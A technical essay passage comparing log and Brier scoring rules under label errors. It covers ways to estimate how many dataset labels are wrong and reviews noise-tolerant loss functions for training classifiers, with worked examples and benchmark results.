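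Selten also called the log score hypersensitive, because two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in ordinary distance and still have expected log losses that are arbitrarily far apart. We seldom have theoretical grounds for setting a tiny probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, but the choice can decide which of two theories scores better. Finally, Selten argued that a fair rule should be neutral between two theories when one is right and we don't know which. The wrong theory should incur the same excess loss whichever one it is. The Brier score has this property, but the log score does not, as the insurance example shows.

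McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* defends the log score against the complaints that its penalty can be infinite and that it is hypersensitive to small probabilities. Someone who gave an event zero probability would bet against it at any odds and could lose everything, so an infinite penalty is reasonable. The hypersensitivity has little effect on the expected score unless the forecaster is extremely overconfident, because events with tiny probabilities rarely happen. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, reporting 10⁻¹⁰ raises the expected log loss by only 0.0001.

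McCutcheon argues against neutrality with an example of two forecasters. One gives event A a probability of ½ when the truth is ¼, and the other gives an independent event B a probability of ¼ when the truth is ½. Their excess Brier losses are equal. But if each also gives the other event its true probability, and we score the four possible combinations of A and B as a single question, the excess Brier losses become 4/64 and 5/64, although neither forecaster has made a new mistake. Log losses for independent events add up, so a correct extra forecast leaves the excess log loss unchanged.

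The oldest positive argument for the log score is about betting. Good, in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), connected the encouragement of accurate probability estimates with information theory. According to Bröcker and Smith's *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (2006), he even suggested that the funding of Britain's Met Office should depend on the score. Suppose a gambler divides all her money among the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities. If she gave the actual outcome a probability *p* and the betting odds implied *m*, her wealth is multiplied by *p*/*m*. The logarithm of that factor is the market's log loss minus hers.

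*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) emphasises two properties of the log score, its connection to likelihood and its locality. A forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole record of outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which measures how far the evidence should shift our trust from one to the other. Locality means that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. The log score is the only proper rule with this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. Locality doesn't favour the log score for yes/no questions, because *p* fixes 1 − *p* and so every rule is local.

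Bickel examined five years of multiple-choice exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers. Under the quadratic rule, a student could put more probability on the correct answer than a classmate and still get a lower score. On one question, such reversals would have involved 28% of the class. Even so, ranking students by total exam score gave almost the same order under both rules, with a rank correlation of 0.991.

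Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found much less agreement. Among ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions about world events, the rank correlation between the Brier and log scores was only 0.15. One person, who tended to give extreme forecasts, came third under Brier and last under the log score. Ten people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The two studies are compatible, because the Stanford students knew that the log rule would determine their grades and so had a strong reason to avoid extreme answers.

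Bickel also found that the log score, despite its infinite penalty, caused the least distortion in the reports of risk-averse people paid by their score. Bickel scaled the rules to agree for a perfect forecast and for a forecast of 0.5. On that scale, a yes/no forecaster has less at stake under the log score than under the quadratic rule until the forecast passes about 0.904. Above that, the forecaster has more at stake under the log score, so its advantage does not extend to the tails. Machete objects that the result also assumes a particular form of risk aversion.

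### What wrong labels do to the argument

McCutcheon's answer to the charge of hypersensitivity depends on the improbable event almost never appearing in the record, and label errors undermine it. If 1% of labels are wrong, an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ appears about 1% of the time. The expected log losses of forecasts of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ then differ by 0.115, roughly 1,100 times as much as with clean labels, and false entries cause nearly all of the difference. The expected Brier losses differ by 0.0000002. Selten's worry that an arbitrary choice between two tiny numbers could decide a contest is therefore much more serious when the error rate is well above those numbers.

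The likelihood argument has a related weakness. The log weight, 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), is one divided by the variance of a yes/no outcome with probability *t*. Buja and colleagues point out that a weight function implies how precise each observation is, and the log weight implies that outcomes of near-certain events are very precise. With 2% of labels flipped, the recorded outcome of an event with a true probability of 0.001 has a variance of about 0.0205 instead of 0.001, so the log weight overstates its precision by a factor of about 20. The Bayes factor is still valid for forecasts of the recorded outcome, but not for forecasts of the true outcome unless they are first adjusted for the error rate.

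How large the error rate must be to do damage depends on the forecasts we want to compare. Take the event with a true probability of 0.0001 again, and compare a forecaster who reports this correctly with one who says 0.01. With plenty of data and symmetric errors, the results are:

| Label error rate | Better log score | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.2% | the correct forecast | the correct forecast |
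| About 0.2% to 0.5% | the overestimate | the correct forecast |
| Above about 0.5% | the overestimate | the overestimate |

Brier favours the correct forecast over a wider range of error rates than the log score does, but the range is still narrow. At an error rate of 2%, both rules favour the overestimate, by 0.083 under the log score and 0.0003 under Brier, so the error affects the rest of the test less under Brier. When labels are very clean, the log score is the better choice because it favours the correct forecast by a margin large enough to matter in a mixed test.

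The betting argument still holds when labels contain errors if the forecaster's goal is to make money, because bookmakers and prediction markets pay out on the recorded result. A gambler who expects the record to be wrong 1% of the time should allow for that in her bets, and the log score measures her success correctly.

Locality can also become more useful when labels are wrong and there are several classes. Suppose two forecasters each give 0.1 to a class that is wrongly recorded as correct. One puts the remaining 0.9 on the true class, and the other spreads it evenly over three classes. The log loss is 2.3 for both, because it depends only on the probability given to the recorded class. The Brier loss, summed over the classes, is 1.62 for the forecaster who identified the true class and 1.08 for the other.

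## Estimating how many labels are wrong, and which ones

The labels alone are not enough to estimate the error rate ε, so someone has to go back to the evidence for at least some of the items. A random sample is a sensible place to start because it requires no assumptions about where the errors are. Other labellers and strong models can then help find more of the individual errors.

### Re-checking a random sample

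One way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to have someone who knows the subject answer a random sample of the dataset without seeing the recorded labels, and then to recheck every mismatch. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a program that writes forecasting questions and later looks up the answers. An expert forecaster resolved 100 of its 1,499 questions by hand and found that the program had got four wrong. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, the estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

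Suppose we want to know whether a key has an error rate of 1% or 3%. A sample of 100 items is too small, because the chance of finding exactly two errors is 18% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one. In a sample of 400, we expect four errors or twelve. If we conclude that the rate is 3% whenever we find eight or more errors, we will be wrong about 5% of the time when the rate is 1%, and about 9% of the time when it is 3%. So about 400 items are enough to tell the two rates apart. Measuring a 3% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 items.

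These figures assume we fix the sample size in advance. An auditor who recalculates the interval after every item, and stops when it looks good, will be wrong more often. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor stops. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, an existing method of this type needed a median of 4,021 expert checks to measure the error rate to within two percentage points, while the paper's new method needed 603. The new method draws more records from the groups where earlier checks suggest the most uncertainty, and weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even when the guesses about uncertainty are poor.

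### Comparing independent labellers

A second labeller is often cheaper than an expert. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026), Khan and Misri used one to estimate label noise. One language model had written and labelled their data, and a model from another family then answered the 1,065 test items without seeing the labels. It disagreed with 37 of the labels, or 3.5%. Khan and Misri had also trained a small classifier on labels they had deliberately corrupted at several known rates. Interpolating between those runs, they estimated that a 3.5% error rate would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if the errors were symmetric, and by 1.3 points if each error replaced the right answer with the one most easily confused with it.

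A disagreement rate is not an error rate, though. On a yes/no task, if two labellers are wrong with probabilities ε and *a*, and both are wrong on the same item with probability *s*, they disagree with probability

*d* = ε + *a* − 2*s*.

If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, *s* is ε², and a disagreement rate of 3.5% means each is wrong about 1.8% of the time. If instead each is wrong 5% of the time and they share most of their errors, so that *s* is 4%, they disagree on only 2% of items. Anyone who assumes independence will then estimate their error rates at about 1%.

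Labellers often make the same errors when they share something, such as a source or a training set. Khan and Misri had their first model screen its own data by answering each item again without seeing the intended answer, and they dropped the items where its two answers differed. As they point out, this can't remove a mistake that the model makes both times. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of whether AI systems apply written policies correctly, where the same error can affect both the reference answers and the procedure for checking them.

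With three labellers we can do without the assumption of equal accuracy. If their errors are symmetric and independent, then 1 − 2*d*₁₂ = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), where the subscripts now number the labellers, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Three disagreement rates therefore determine three error rates:

(1 − 2ε₁)² = (1 − 2*d*₁₂)(1 − 2*d*₁₃)/(1 − 2*d*₂₃).

For example, pairwise disagreement rates of 5.84%, 7.76% and 9.52% among three labellers imply individual error rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. Comparing their labels doesn't reveal mistakes that all three share.

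### Items where a strong model disagrees with the key

Strong models now find errors that experts have missed. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, using answers from the specialists who had contributed them. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, failed one problem and at first seemed to have failed several others. For each of the others, the specialists found a subtle error in their own solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

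Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, did this on a larger scale. GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt at 98 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by academic experts, and the team had physicists examine those 98. The physicists blamed a faulty question or reference answer in 86 cases, the grading program in four and the model in eight. Such verdicts need a second opinion, because across the four benchmarks the team audited in this way, two reviewers of the same item agreed only 71% of the time, and a third had to settle the rest.

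Re-checking only the disputed items finds errors efficiently, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. The error rate among disputed items is much higher than the overall rate. Dividing the number of errors found by the size of the dataset gives a rate that is too low, because it misses every wrong label that the model matched.

ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, shows how large these biases can be, because people have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 66 classifiers all got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of these, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Guo links the two rates by

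θ = π*c*/*f*,

where π is the error rate in the whole set, *f* is the share of items selected for checking, *c* is the share of all wrong labels that the selection catches, and θ is the error rate among the selected items. Here *f* is 3.8%, so *c* is about 21%. An auditor who re-checked only these images would miss four-fifths of the wrong labels and report an error rate of 2.3%.

Using several models only partly solves the problem. The audit of Arabic benchmarks in *Jais 3* (2026) covered every item that at least one strong model got wrong, so it could not detect defects in items where all the models matched the key. Correcting only the labels that differ from one model's answers also favors that model, because a correction can raise its accuracy but never lower it.

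An auditor can estimate the overall error rate by re-checking a random sample of the unflagged items as well as the flagged ones, and weighting each group's error rate by its size. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) flags items on which stronger models seem to do worse than weaker ones. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. In a benchmark of 10,000 items with 500 flagged, those rates would mean 405 bad items among the flagged and 285 among the rest. That is 6.9% of the benchmark, and an auditor who checked only the flagged items would miss about two-fifths of the bad ones.

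### Error rates by class

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one class. In Lin and colleagues' wildlife records, mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common, related species barely changes the measured diversity. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them. Such scores can determine payments to landowners.

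We can estimate the class error rates ε₁ and ε₀ by re-checking a sample from each recorded class and then working back to the true classes. Suppose a screening programme has recorded 500 positives and 9,500 negatives. We re-check 200 of each and find 20 errors among the positives and four among the negatives. Scaled up, that is 50 false positives and 190 missed cases, for an overall error rate of 2.4%. The programme missed 190 of the 450 + 190 = 640 true cases, so ε₁ is about 30%, while ε₀ is 50 out of 9,360 true negatives, or 0.5%. The estimate of ε₁ is very uncertain because it depends on only four errors. A 95% interval for the error rate among recorded negatives runs from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts ε₁ between about 10% and 50%, so further checks would be most useful among the negatives.

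### Confident learning

If expert checks are too expensive, a model can stand in for the reviewer. The best-known method of this kind comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on part of the data and let it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take the items recorded as that class and average the probability that the model gives to it. This average is the threshold for the class.
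3. Count an item as truly belonging to a class if the model's probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable. If none does, leave the item out.
4. Tabulate recorded class against inferred class, and scale each row up to the full number of items recorded in that class.

Suppose 200 items are recorded as "yes" and 800 as "no". Among the recorded "yes" items, the model counts 120 as "yes" and 30 as "no", and leaves out 50. Scaling these counts up to all 200 items gives 160 and 40. Among the recorded "no" items, it counts 30 as "yes" and 570 as "no", which scale to 40 and 760. An estimated 40 items in each group are therefore mislabelled, for an error rate of 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Of the 200 items inferred to be "yes", 40 are recorded as "no", so the estimate of ε₁ is 20%. Of the 800 inferred to be "no", 40 are recorded as "yes", so the estimate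 of ε₀ is 5%.

The separate thresholds keep the method from assigning too many items to a class on which the model is overconfident. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions. The chance of an error must depend only on the true class, and any inaccuracy in the model's probabilities must be too small to move them across a threshold. The proof starts from an ideal case in which all items of the same true class get the same probabilities, which is reasonable for clear photographs but not for forecasts. If it rains on a day with a 10% chance of rain, a good model gives the correct label a low probability, and confident learning may count that label as an error.

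Even on photographs, the results of confident learning need checking. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten well-known datasets. Crowd workers who reviewed the flagged items confirmed 51% of them on average, but only 54 out of 275 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors the method picks out on CIFAR-10 do not match those people recognise. Confident learning is therefore more useful for deciding which labels to re-check than for estimating ε.

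### Error rates that audits have found

In 2025, Paleka and colleagues put the error rate for automatically settled forecasting questions at 1% to 5%. That range is still a fair guide, and the 4.9% found in the random check of January 2026 falls within it. People do somewhat better. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that human answers submitted to UMA, a system for settling prediction markets, are 98.2% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the older language model GPT-4o. Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of question. In one test, language models answered 99.7% of questions about sports results correctly.

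Error rates in AI benchmarks vary much more. The 2021 audit of ten datasets found an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because nobody re-checked the unflagged items. In October 2026, *SALUS* reported a random check of 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning ordinary questions into database queries. The check found 68 faulty tasks (34%), and BIRD's maintainers had changed only 21 of them in their November 2025 update. Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions in a condensed matter physics benchmark, regardless of how the model had answered, and found faults in 30. They counted ambiguous wording as a fault, so fewer than 30 reference answers were wrong.

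An estimated error rate can depend as much on how an error is defined as on the quality of the labels. The ImageNet error rate is 11.1% according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to another, and the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Because published figures vary this much, an error rate borrowed from another dataset is a poor substitute for checking a random sample of the dataset's own labels.

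### Probabilities smaller than the error rate

Labels with an error rate of ε cannot by themselves check stated probabilities much below ε. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, events with a true probability of 0.001 will be labeled "yes" 1.10% of the time, and events with a true probability of 0.0001 will be labeled "yes" 1.01% of the time. Telling these probabilities apart about as reliably as the 400-item sample separates 1% from 3% would take about 5,400 events with perfect labels, but about 114,000 with these labels, even if we knew ε exactly. We would also have to know ε to within about 0.04 percentage points, which would take roughly 240,000 re-checks.

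Labels that are sometimes wrong can still expose large forecasting mistakes. If a forecaster gives a set of events a 0.1% chance each and the recorded answer is "yes" for 6% of them, a 1% label error rate can't explain the difference. The relevant error rate is the one for near-certain questions, which may be lower than average if those questions are easy to settle, or higher if someone has tampered with their labels.

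For rare events, re-checking only the "yes" entries takes much less work than cleaning the whole dataset. If 5,400 events each have a true probability of 0.001 and 1% of labels are wrong, the record will contain about 59 "yes" entries, of which about 54 are false. Re-checking those 59 separates the real events from the errors. Checking only these surprising entries is safe here because the "no" entries would contain only about 0.05 of the five or so real events. If the record-keepers often miss real events, as in the screening example, the "no" entries need a random check too.

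## Choosing a loss to train a classifier on noisy labels

Engineers usually train classifiers with log loss, or cross-entropy. If some labels are wrong, they can switch to the Brier score (squared loss on probabilities) or to a noise-tolerant loss, which gives up strict propriety so that label errors don't change the best classifier. Classifiers trained with noise-tolerant losses have the highest accuracy on benchmarks with many wrong labels, but they output poor probabilities, and with some of these losses they barely learn when there are many classes. The same probabilities minimize both log loss and the Brier score in expectation, so the choice between them depends on how limited the model is and how well it trains with each.

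### A threshold in the wrong place

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, use three points to show how log loss can pick a worse classifier when labels are wrong. The points lie at 5, 10 and 11 on a line, and only the one at 11 is a true "yes". The model gives a point at *x* the probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* − *c*))) of being a "yes", and training can adjust only the threshold *c*. With correct labels, the threshold that minimizes log loss is 10.51, which classifies all three points correctly. If errors flip each label with probability 0.3, the threshold that minimizes expected log loss is 9.86, which misclassifies the point at 10.

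Log loss is lowest at the threshold where the model's three probabilities add up to the same total as the recorded ones, which are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The point at 5 is too far from any sensible threshold to get a probability near 0.3, and the model gives it 0.008. To keep the total at 1.3, the probabilities of the other two points rise to 0.53 and 0.76.

Training the same model with the Brier score avoids the mistake. The Brier slope multiplies each point's gap between *p* and *q̃* by *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.004 for the point at 5, so that point has little effect and the threshold moves only from 10.50 to 10.49. The near-zero slopes that make Brier slow to correct a bad forecast are useful here. Log loss also avoids the mistake if training can adjust the steepness of the curve as well as the threshold. The threshold is then 10.17, although the point at 10 gets a probability of 0.49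 and is barely classified correctly.

Label errors can reduce a linear classifier trained with log loss to guessing, even on data that a straight line separates perfectly. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* recounts a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio, who constructed data on which symmetric errors at any rate above zero have this effect. The proof covers a family of convex losses, including the exponential loss used in boosting. Flexible models avoid this failure because they can match the probability of the recorded label at every input.

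Squared error also avoids this problem when applied to a linear score with labels coded as −1 and +1. Symmetric errors at rate ε multiply the expected label by 1 − 2ε. The least-squares solution is proportional to the labels, so every weight shrinks by the same factor and no score changes sign. On the three points, the least-squares line crosses zero at 10.14 at any error rate below one half.

A loss can be tolerant in this sense without producing a more accurate classifier. Manwani and Sastry compared logistic regression, which uses log loss, with least squares on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. As the label error rate rose from zero to 30%, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 98.7% to 90.1%. Least squares fell from 92.7% to the same 90.1%, so its drop was smaller mainly because it started lower. Its guarantee of tolerance also fails if the error rate varies between inputs.

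### Losses that add up to a constant

The absolute loss tolerates symmetric errors on yes/no questions because its losses for "yes" and "no" always add up to 1. The same argument works for *K* classes. Write *L*(*k*) for the loss of a given forecast if the label is *k*, and suppose the true label is *y*. Symmetric errors leave *y* in place with probability 1 − ε and turn it into each of the other labels with probability ε/(*K* − 1). The expected loss on recorded labels is therefore

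(1 − ε) *L*(*y*) + (ε/(*K* − 1)) × (sum of *L* over the other labels)

= (1 − ε*K*/(*K* − 1)) *L*(*y*) + (ε/(*K* − 1)) × (sum of *L* over all labels).

The symmetry condition requires the sum of the loss over all labels to be the same for every forecast. When it holds, the last term can't affect which forecast is best. If ε is also below (*K* − 1)/*K*, the factor in front of *L*(*y*) is positive, so the best classifier on correct labels is also the best on recorded ones.

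| Loss | Sum over all labels, even forecast | Sum, fully confident forecast | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 2*K* − 2 | 2*K* − 2 | always 18 |
| Brier | *K* − 1 | 2*K* − 2 | 9 to 18 |
| Log | *K* ln *K* | infinite | 23 to infinity |

The absolute loss in this table is the sum over classes of the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which equals 2 − 2*p* when the forecast assigns probability *p* to the recorded class. Under the Brier and log losses, label errors in effect add a penalty on confidence, which is mild for Brier and unbounded for log.

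*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proves that the condition is sufficient for two classes. The 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, meets it, and so do several smooth approximations such as the sigmoid loss. None of the standard convex losses does, which is a drawback because a linear model is easy to train with a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum.

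*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* proposes a convex loss that does meet the condition. For a score *v*, this "unhinged" loss is 1 − *v* if the label is "yes" and 1 + *v* if it is "no", so the two add up to 2. No other convex loss has a constant sum, apart from rescaled or shifted versions of this one. The unhinged loss falls without limit as a correct score grows, so users have to limit scores to between −*B* and *B*. The best score is then *B* for every case more likely than not to be a "yes", and −*B* for the rest. The paper also proves that ordinary convex losses approach the unhinged solution if a strong penalty keeps the model's weights small. Users of logistic regression can therefore get much of this protection by regularizing heavily, without changing their loss.

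### What noise tolerance costs

Olmin and Lindsten prove that no noise-tolerant loss is strictly proper. A loss is noise-tolerant only if the same forecast is best with and without label errors. Under a strictly proper loss, the single best forecast is the probability of the recorded label, so it changes whenever label errors change that probability.

During training under any proper rule, one "yes" label pulls a forecast of 0.001 up as strongly as 999 "no" labels pull it down. Under the absolute loss, one "yes" balances one "no" at every forecast, so training amounts to a majority vote among similar cases and pushes the forecast towards 0 or 1. The vote is robust because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but it discards the frequencies. Groups of patients with true risks of 0.01 and 0.45 both get a forecast of 0.

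Olmin and Lindsten show that for yes/no questions, the best forecasts under any loss that meets the symmetry condition take only two values, so nobody can recover the true probabilities from them. Label noise also distorts the probabilities from a classifier trained with log or Brier loss, but anyone who knows the error rate can correct them.

### Generalised cross-entropy

A compromise comes from Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. If *p* is the probability given to the recorded class, their loss is

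(1 − *p*^γ)/γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 0 the formula becomes the log loss, and at 1 it is 1 − *p*, the absolute loss up to scale. The largest possible loss is 1/γ, so every setting above 0 is bounded.

Unlike the beta family, which also starts from the log loss, generalised cross-entropy is not proper at any setting above 0. For a yes/no question with recorded probability *q̃*, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

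*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*q̃*/(1 − *q̃*))^(1/(1 − γ)).

The best forecast therefore raises the recorded odds to a power, which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 3.3 at γ = 0.7. With 20% of labels flipped, the forecasts are:

| γ | Largest loss | Forecast for a certain event | Forecast for a true probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log) | none | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
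| 1 (absolute) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.7 the exaggeration almost cancels the errors for events that are certain, but it makes forecasts of uncertain events much too confident. This may be acceptable if most inputs have an obvious right answer, as clear photographs do, but 0.7 is a poor choice for forecasting medical risks or weather.

In training, the formula multiplies each example's log-loss gradient by *p*^γ, so an example counts for less when the model gives its label a low probability. Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that is flat wherever *p* is 0.5 or less, which gives those examples a gradient of zero. With ten classes, this would exclude nearly every example at the start of training. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore choose which examples to leave out repeatedly during training.

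### Accuracy on recent benchmarks

Researchers usually test these losses by corrupting the labels of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe that generalised cross-entropy is still infinitely steep at *p* = 0. They measure a loss by its variation ratio, which is its steepest slope in *p* divided by its shallowest. The ratio is 1 for the absolute loss and infinite for log. They prove that a loss is fully noise-tolerant if its ratio is no more than the chance that a label is right divided by the chance of the most common mistake. With ten classes and 80% symmetric errors, the limit is 0.2/(0.8/9), or 2.25.

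One of their losses is −ln(*p* + *a*), whose ratio is (1 + *a*)/*a*. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 they set *a* to 5, for a ratio of 1.2. The best forecast is then 1 for any class whose recorded probability is at least 1.2 times that of every other class. For yes/no questions with symmetric errors, setting *a* to ε/(1 − 2ε) makes the best forecast equal to the true probability, and the formula becomes a log loss corrected for a known error rate. With 20% errors, *a* would be one third, so a setting of 5 does far more than correct for the errors.

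*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) builds losses from two parts. The first is any loss on the recorded class minus a multiple of the average loss over the other classes. If the multiple is 1, this part sums to zero over all labels, so it meets the symmetry condition for any starting loss. The second part compares the recorded class with each other class in turn. It discourages the model from raising the probabilities of unrelated classes along with that of a wrong label.

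In the following table of test accuracies, in percent, the first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last from Hu and Ma. Both papers used the same network designs, and their log-loss results on these tests differ by no more than about two points. The loss in the variation-bounded row combines −ln(*p* + *a*) with another noise-tolerant loss.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, no added errors | 40% symmetric | 40% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, no added errors | 40% symmetric | 40% class-dependent | Human errors |
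|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 90.5 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 71.0 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.1 | 83.7 | 69.1 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| Variation-bounded | 91.8 | 87.7 | 79.2 | 72.5 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| Quadratic base function | 91.6 | 87.6 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 60.3 | 59.8 |

The newer losses beat log loss by more than 25 points when the errors are symmetric, and do no worse than log loss when there are no added errors. Generalised cross-entropy is less reliable. It scores seven points below log loss on CIFAR-100 without added errors, and also does worse than log loss on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent errors.

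The gains are smaller when the label errors arose naturally. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with unreliable labels, Hu and Ma report 68.0% accuracy with log loss and 70.0% with the better of their two losses. On a 50-class subset of WebVision, a collection of images from web searches, the same losses give 65.5% and 72.2%. If only a few percent of the labels are wrong, the gain is likely to be much smaller than the 25 points in the table.

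The comparison also makes log loss look worse than it has to be. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies after the last pass through the data, when a network trained with log loss has had time to memorize wrong labels that it would not have learned with early stopping. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) found that changing only the learning rate could make log loss look robust on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

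Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, trained models to transcribe continuous signing, using an extra loss on approximate frame-by-frame labels. Replacing log loss with a more robust loss in this extra term lowered the word error rate by 1.7 to 3.2 points. The advantage fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 points when they adjusted the weights so that the two losses had the same initial slope. Most of the improvement had come from giving the approximate labels less weight overall, which they could also do with log loss.

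### Evidence on calibration

The main experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Hu and Ma measure accuracy, not calibration. Shitara and Ochiai also compared losses by accuracy in a second task, recognising single signs from a vocabulary of 2,731. With 20% symmetric label errors, one of their models reached 36.2% accuracy under log loss and 46.2% under generalised cross-entropy. A team that needs probabilities can't choose a loss from accuracies like these, because a loss can raise accuracy while distorting the probabilities.

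When some training labels are wrong, squared loss seems to give accuracy between that of log loss and absolute loss, as we would expect from the ranges in the table of sums. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) summarises earlier work that found this order. The evidence on calibration is less direct, because the comparisons of squared and log loss used data without deliberate label errors. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.010 for squared loss and 0.028 for log loss on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 0.068 for squared loss and 0.094 for log loss.

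Results on language tasks are often the reverse. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) fine-tuned the language model BERT on several such tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the gap was 19.8 percentage points for squared loss and 6.7 for log loss, though the two were nearly equally accurate. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, squared loss had the smaller gap, 4.2 points against 7.4 for log loss. For a different model trained on text8, a text-prediction task, the gap was 57.6 points for squared loss and 5.8 for log loss.

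Both papers apply squared error to the network's raw scores rather than to probabilities, so this is not quite the Brier score. The results don't show which loss gives better probabilities when labels are wrong. Symmetric label errors make a well-fitted model underconfident, so an overconfident network may look better calibrated by chance. The safest way to choose is to train with both losses and compare the forecasts on a few hundred examples with re-checked labels.

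### Slow starts and many classes

A network usually starts by giving each of *K* classes a probability near 1/*K*. The pull of a label on its own class's score at that moment depends heavily on the loss:

| Classes | Log | Generalised, γ = 0.7 | Brier | Absolute (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

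A higher learning rate only partly makes up for a small initial gradient. With 100 classes, the gradient of the absolute loss is 25 times as large at *p* = 0.5 as at the beginning, so a rate high enough to start training may be far too high later. Brier has the same problem when applied to probabilities, which is a reason to be careful with it if there are hundreds of classes.

On correctly labelled CIFAR-100 data, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data with log loss, but at most 38.3% in 2,000 passes with the absolute loss. In one comparison, Ou and Zhang got 71.0% accuracy with log loss and 9.9% with the absolute loss, although on CIFAR-10 the two losses gave accuracies within about a point of each other. On 400 classes from WebVision, the absolute loss gave 0.25% accuracy, the same as guessing.

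This failure appears in training curves as low accuracy on both the training and test data. In Ou and Zhang's CIFAR-100 runs, the network trained with the absolute loss classified 10.3% of the training examples and 9.9% of the test examples correctly. With log loss, the figures were nearly 100% and 71%. With normalised cross-entropy, which divides the log loss by its sum over all labels, accuracy climbs at first but stalls at about 30% on both sets because the gradient starts large and shrinks too quickly.

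Ou and Zhang fixed the absolute loss's slow start by rescaling its gradient so that the gradient's initial size no longer depends on the number of classes. Accuracy under the absolute loss rose to 71.0% on correctly labelled CIFAR-100 data and 71.9% on the 400 WebVision classes. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric label errors, it was 60.6%, compared with 39.9% for log loss. Symmetric cross-entropy addresses the same problem by using a weighted sum of the absolute loss and the log loss, so the log term can get training started.

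Shitara and Ochiai found that one setting of symmetric cross-entropy worked in all nine of their conditions for single signs, but the best γ for generalised cross-entropy changed with the network and the error rate. Results for both losses varied between runs 2 to 11 times as much as those for log loss, so a single training run is not enough to choose between them.

### Hard examples, late overfitting and rare classes

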